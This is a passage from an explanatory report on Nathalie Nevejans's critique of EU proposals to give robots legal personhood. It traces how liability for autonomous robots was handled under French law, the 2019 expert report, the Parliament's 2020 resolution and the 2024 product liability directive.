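Her last objection is symbolic. She argues that making a person of something neither alive nor conscious would probably demote humanity to the rank of a machine. Granting companies legal personality has not demoted people in this way, but companies have no face or voice, and people already tend to treat humanlike robots as more than machines. A legal term such as "electronic person" could encourage this tendency. Legislators could avoid most of that risk by choosing a plainer name.

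### "Erase the responsibility of manufacturers"

Nevejans's most practical objection appears in Delcker's report, where she says that with legal personhood "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers".

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, had already made a similar case. Its opinion on AI, adopted on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions, opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI (European Economic and Social Committee, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017, in Polish). Its main reason was that liability law prevents harm as well as compensating for it. A manufacturer has less reason to test its robots properly if the robot is liable for accidents instead of the company. The Committee expected this moral hazard among users as well as developers, and it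 also warned of deliberate abuse. It repeated the argument in a position paper (European Economic and Social Committee, 2019), insisting that "machines remain machines", which is almost exactly what Delvaux said electronic personality was meant to ensure.

Pagallo discusses a version of the objection made by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability. They added that a robot could run out of money. A court cannot imprison an insolvent robot, and no other penalty would be much of a deterrent.

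The strength of the objection depends on what happens to everyone else's liability. If a robot with electronic personhood held €50,000 and caused €400,000 of harm, its money would leave €350,000 of the harm uncovered.

| Legal arrangement | Who bears the remaining €350,000 |
|---|---|
| The robot's liability replaces the maker's | The victim |
| The maker's liability continues alongside the robot's | The maker, if the victim can establish its liability and it can pay; otherwise the victim |
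| Insurance is compulsory and covers the full amount | The insurer, which recovers its costs through premiums |

Under the first arrangement, Nevejans is right. If the maker would otherwise have owed the full €400,000, it now owes nothing beyond what it put into the robot's fund, so it has an incentive to keep that fund small. Legislators could require a larger fund, but they would have to guess how much harm a robot might do.

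Under the second, the maker remains responsible. The new status helps the victim a little in the case that worried the Parliament, where nobody can find a defect or a careless human. The victim receives €50,000 instead of nothing, though €350,000 of the loss is still uncompensated.

The effect of the third, insurance, depends on who pays the premiums and how the insurer sets them. If makers pay, and pay more for unsafe robots, they still have a reason to be careful. If every owner pays the same flat premium, victims are compensated but the Committee's worry about prevention remains. A policy with a low limit would again leave victims with part of the loss.

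The Parliament did not choose between these arrangements. Paragraph 59(f) does not specify whether anyone besides the robot would be liable, although paragraph 56 kept responsibility with humans for the time being. Delvaux's draft was closer to the first arrangement because it lowered other people's responsibility as robots grew more autonomous. Some supporters seem to have wanted that. Lucchetti expected the existing model, in which the maker or owner pays, to become defunct once machines were fully autonomous, and Delcker describes advocates who preferred giving robots a legal status to placing the burden on manufacturers and owners.

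Nevejans had good reason to fear that electronic personhood would protect manufacturers, but she was wrong to present this as certain. Pagallo regards it as an empirical question whether the law can keep such machines accountable, and he points to Japan, which opened a special zone for testing robots in Tsukuba in 2011, partly to learn how to regulate them. On compensation, though, the invented example supports Nevejans. Compulsory insurance pays the victim most reliably, and an insurer can cover a robot's owner or maker, as it does with a car, without the robot being a person.

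## Who should pay when an autonomous robot causes harm

Nevejans wants a person or company to pay for the harm a robot does, and she thinks existing law can usually identify which one. In her 2017 article, she writes that under the French Civil Code a victim can claim against the robot's producer, who is liable for defects, or against the person who was using it.

### Producers and users under French law

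Product liability in France comes from the EU directive of 1985, under which a producer is liable even to someone who bought nothing from it. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Nevejans counts a robot's software as part of the product, so an error in the code can be a defect.

The defect is the hardest part to prove. French courts treat a product as defective only if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, so being dangerous is not enough. A home robot that cannot perceive a room well enough to move around it safely, for example, would be defective. Missing information can also be a defect. If a care robot cannot detect a child's hand under its wheels, the producer must warn buyers explicitly.

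Even then, a producer in France may escape liability under the development-risk defence. This applies if the scientific and technical knowledge available when the producer put the robot on the market could not have revealed the defect. Complying with technical standards is not a defence.

Custodian liability falls on whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing, usually its owner. French courts have applied it to escalators, lifts and automatic shop doors. The victim only needs to show that the thing played a part in causing the damage, not that it was defective or even dangerous. Courts presume that the thing played a part if it touched the victim. The custodian can rely on *force majeure* (an overwhelming outside event) or the victim's own fault as a defence, but not on having been careful.

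### When the user loses control

The rule seems to suit autonomous robots because a thing can have a custodian even when no one is moving it. But custody depends on actual control, and a person who sends a robot off to work by itself may have little control over it. Nevejans offers three ways to keep the user liable.

Without new legislation, courts could treat assigning a task to a robot as a way of keeping control of it. French legal writers already reason this way about thrown objects, holding that the thrower remains custodian during the flight because he chose the path. The comparison is imperfect because a robot works out its own path.

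Animals are a closer parallel. Under the Civil Code, the owner or user of an animal is liable for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped. Legislators could extend this rule to robots or write a similar one for them.

The most protective option for victims would copy France's 1985 law on road accidents. Whenever an autonomous robot was involved in an accident that harmed a third party, its user would have to compensate the victim, even if the robot had malfunctioned, and special insurance would cover the cost. Nevejans considers this too cumbersome for many autonomous robots.

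Nevejans illustrates the routes with a robot lawnmower that leaves its area and injures a child. The child's family could sue the owner as custodian. If the blades touched the child, a court would presume that the mower had caused the injury, and the owner's careful maintenance would be no defence. The owner might argue that they had lost control of the mower, but any of the three options would defeat that argument.

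A claim against the producer would be harder, because sharp blades alone don't make a mower defective. If the mower crossed the edge of the lawn because its sensors failed, the family would have a good case. If the owner had marked the boundary in the wrong place despite clear instructions, the mower would have worked as designed, and only the owner would be liable. The family might need an expert to find out which had happened.

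### Abnormal or unforeseeable?

Nevejans considers the mower's behaviour abnormal but foreseeable, and she thinks the same of robots that learn from experience. They may do things nobody ordered, but still within the range of what people can anticipate. Behaviour would be unforeseeable only if it fell outside everything people could have imagined, including the dangerous possibilities. In her Caen slides, she describes this as a complete break with the robot's initial programming.

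Nevejans argues that EU machinery law would already prohibit selling a dangerously unpredictable robot, since nobody could guard against the risk. If a producer sold one anyway, she would treat its unpredictability as a defect and make the producer pay. The producer profits from the robot and can limit its behaviour when designing it, while the user can do nothing about it. Making users pay would also leave producers indifferent to the danger. She would allow one possible exception, for an unpredictable robot that offers benefits no other technology does, if they outweigh the risks to society.

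The distinction depends on how broadly one describes an accident. It is always foreseeable that a moving machine might hit somebody, but the exact combination of sensor readings and learned responses behind a particular collision may not be. Under the broad description, her rule about unpredictable robots would hardly ever apply, because almost no accident is unforeseeable, while under the narrow one it would apply to many accidents involving robots that learn. The mower example suggests she has the broad description in mind.

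Waymo's driverless cars are a harder test of Nevejans's argument. In 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Nevejans wrote nine years before these incidents, and the application of her argument to them is this report's own.

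Roadworks and police stops are ordinary events, so both kinds of behaviour look abnormal but foreseeable. If someone had been hurt, a claim for a defect would still have depended on whether the cars were as safe as people could legitimately expect. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That might help Waymo rely on Nevejans's exception for exceptionally useful machines, but a good average does not prove that a car that drives into a closed road is free of defects. Her division between producer and user also matters less here, because Waymo both develops the driving technology and operates the cars.

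The development-risk defence is a bigger problem for Nevejans's conclusion. The harder a robot's behaviour is to predict, the easier it is for the producer to argue that nobody could have detected the defect. She could answer that the unpredictability itself is the defect, and that producers know about it when they sell a robot that will keep learning, but her rule would work only if courts accepted that answer.

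### Sharing liability by autonomy and training

Nevejans thinks her approach would make paragraph 56 of the 2017 resolution unnecessary. That paragraph increases a trainer's responsibility with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, which she says is impossible to calculate. In her 2016 study, she had warned that judges unfamiliar with the technology might struggle with the draft version.

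The study also points out that several shops might hire the same robot in turn and each teach it something. After an accident, it could be impossible to tell whose teaching had caused it. Nevejans would hold the hire company liable unless the evidence pointed to someone else. The European Parliament made it harder to establish the cause by asking courts not to confuse skills that come from training with those that depend strictly on self-learning.

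These are good objections to a formula, but they don't rule out making trainers liable. A warehouse manager who teaches a robot to cut across a busy walkway is an obvious person to sue. In 2016 Nevejans herself wrote that the user or owner should be liable for damage a robot causes in use or while learning. A court could also order the defendants to compensate the victim in full first, then let them divide the cost among themselves.

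### Insurance and compensation funds

In her 2016 study, Nevejans preferred insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, to electronic personhood. Insurance still requires liability rules, because an ordinary liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable. In her Caen slides, she recognised that insurance could not replace the manufacturer's central role in making robots safe.

The options Nevejans cited in support, paragraphs 31(a) to (e) of the draft report before the European Parliament, differ less from personhood than she implied. Under paragraph 31(c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could have limited liability if the robot had a compensation fund. Victims could claim for property damage only up to the fund's limit, which would not apply to other kinds of damage.

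If a robot with a €50,000 fund burned down a workshop worth €400,000, the owner would lose €350,000, just as if an electronic person with €50,000 were the only one liable. The fund could therefore protect manufacturers from property claims in the way Nevejans feared personhood would, although the distinction she draws between the fund and personhood still holds for injuries.

Nevejans probably did not intend to endorse a cap. In the same study she gave her "full support" to the principle that the law should not reduce a victim's compensation because a robot caused the damage. But when she quoted paragraph 26 of the draft, she left out its opening words, which exclude damage to property. The principle she supported is therefore broader than the draft's, and it conflicts with an option she cited with approval.

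Paragraph 59(c) of the Parliament's final version offered limited liability to those who contributed to a fund and jointly took out insurance, and it no longer expressly confined the limit to property damage. Nevejans reproduced this version in her slides and wrote there that a fund or special insurance could be set up for autonomous robots. To preserve the contrast between her position and personhood, she would need to reject the limit on liability and keep the fund as a supplement to the producer's liability.

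### How much of the law needs to change?

Nevejans became more confident in existing law between 2016 and 2017. In the study, she wrote that "whole chapters on civil liability law" might need rethinking, particularly where damage was hard to trace to human error. In the article, she called the supposed legal gap exaggerated. In her slides from July 2017, she took a position between the two, that the law was still suitable for robotics but slightly less so for autonomous machines. The Irish Times reported that in the 2018 open letter, she and the other signatories accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of robots' unpredictability and capacity to learn.

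The two positions are partly compatible. Nevejans had said only that the law "might" need rethinking, and even in 2017 two of her three options for keeping users liable required legislation. She always opposed making the robot liable.

Her later confidence also depends a lot on French law. Under French custodian liability, victims can claim compensation without proving fault, even when the robot was not defective. EU law harmonises producers' liability for defective products but leaves most other liability rules to the member states. Where national law requires proof that the user was at fault, a victim who cannot prove a defect may get no compensation. The gap in compensation could therefore be small in France and larger elsewhere.

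### What the EU decided

The European Commission published its first communication on AI on 25 April 2018. Its section on safety and liability does not mention legal personality for robots, which Nevejans had feared. The Commission accepted that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had foreseen when they entered service, and said it was assessing whether the liability rules were still suitable. It promised guidance on the product liability directive and a wider report by mid-2019. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), regretted the lack of a clear commitment to update the rules.

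The communication appeared thirteen days after the open letter. The timing is consistent with what Nevejans hoped for, but there is no evidence that the Commission had planned to propose robot personality and changed its mind because of the letter. In 2017, Commissioner Moedas had not promised a new status, and the European Economic and Social Committee had already opposed one.

#### The 2019 expert report

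The Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies came close to Nevejans's position. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), it concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality because existing persons or bodies could and should be held responsible for the harm. The group found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection but needed some adjustment.

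The 2019 report "Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies" would have gone further than Nevejans in helping victims of defective products. It recommended dropping the development-risk defence for emerging digital technologies and shifting the burden of proof to the producer when proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. Producers would also be liable for defects that appeared after sale, as long as they still controlled the product's updates.

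The group also proposed strict liability for operators, meaning those who control the risk and benefit from the technology. It had in mind technologies used in non-private places that can typically cause significant harm. This might include a delivery robot on a pavement but not a mower in a private garden. If the user and a company providing ongoing technical support both counted as operators, the one with more control over the risk would be liable. This answers Nevejans's worry that users would pay for what they cannot control, and the victim would not have to prove a defect.

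The group recommended compulsory insurance mainly for frequent or severe risks that operators could not cover themselves. Compensation funds would help victims who had a valid claim but could not collect the money.

The European Commission published its promised report in February 2020. It called the EU's safety and product liability framework "robust and reliable" but acknowledged that AI and robotics were changing many products.

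#### The Parliament's second resolution

The European Parliament abandoned electronic personhood on 20 October 2020, when it passed the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members stated in the resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The European Parliament asked for a revised product liability directive and a new regulation on claims against operators. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, according to *Regulating high-risk AI*, a note on the proposals by the law firm CMS. The Parliament's draft regulation also required those operators to take out insurance, which Nevejans would have welcomed. But it capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, which went against the principle she had supported in 2016. The Parliament also rejected a publicly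 funded EU compensation scheme as a way to fill gaps in insurance.

The Commission never proposed that regulation. In September 2022 it proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability dependent on fault but made fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still mostly governs users' liability.

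#### The new product liability directive

The EU reformed producers' liability through Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to cover earlier products.

| Issue | What Nevejans described or proposed | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Part of the robot | A product in its own right, including AI systems |
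| Learning | Dangerous unpredictability is a defect | The ability to keep learning is relevant to whether a product is defective |
| Proof | The victim proves damage, defect and causation | The same starting point, but with disclosure of evidence and presumptions that help the victim |
| Development risks | French producers can use the defence | The defence remains, but member states can remove it under certain conditions |
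| Insurance and funds | Both are possible for autonomous robots | Neither is compulsory, but member states may create compensation schemes |

The directive comes closest to Nevejans's position in its rule on learning. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm, which is almost the same conclusion she reached in 2017. The resemblance does not show that she influenced the directive, since the expert group had also recommended a strong role for producers' liability.

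Her position on open-source software differs more from the directive's. In 2016 she wrote that whoever programmed an application for an open-source robot should, in principle, be liable if it caused damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a robot can still be liable for any defect the software causes.

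The new rules would help the injured child's family if the mower reached the market after 9 December. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. The court would also presume a defect if the family showed that an obvious malfunction had caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the family would need to show only that a defect was likely for the court to presume one, although the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by blaming a faulty software update it had supplied after the sale.
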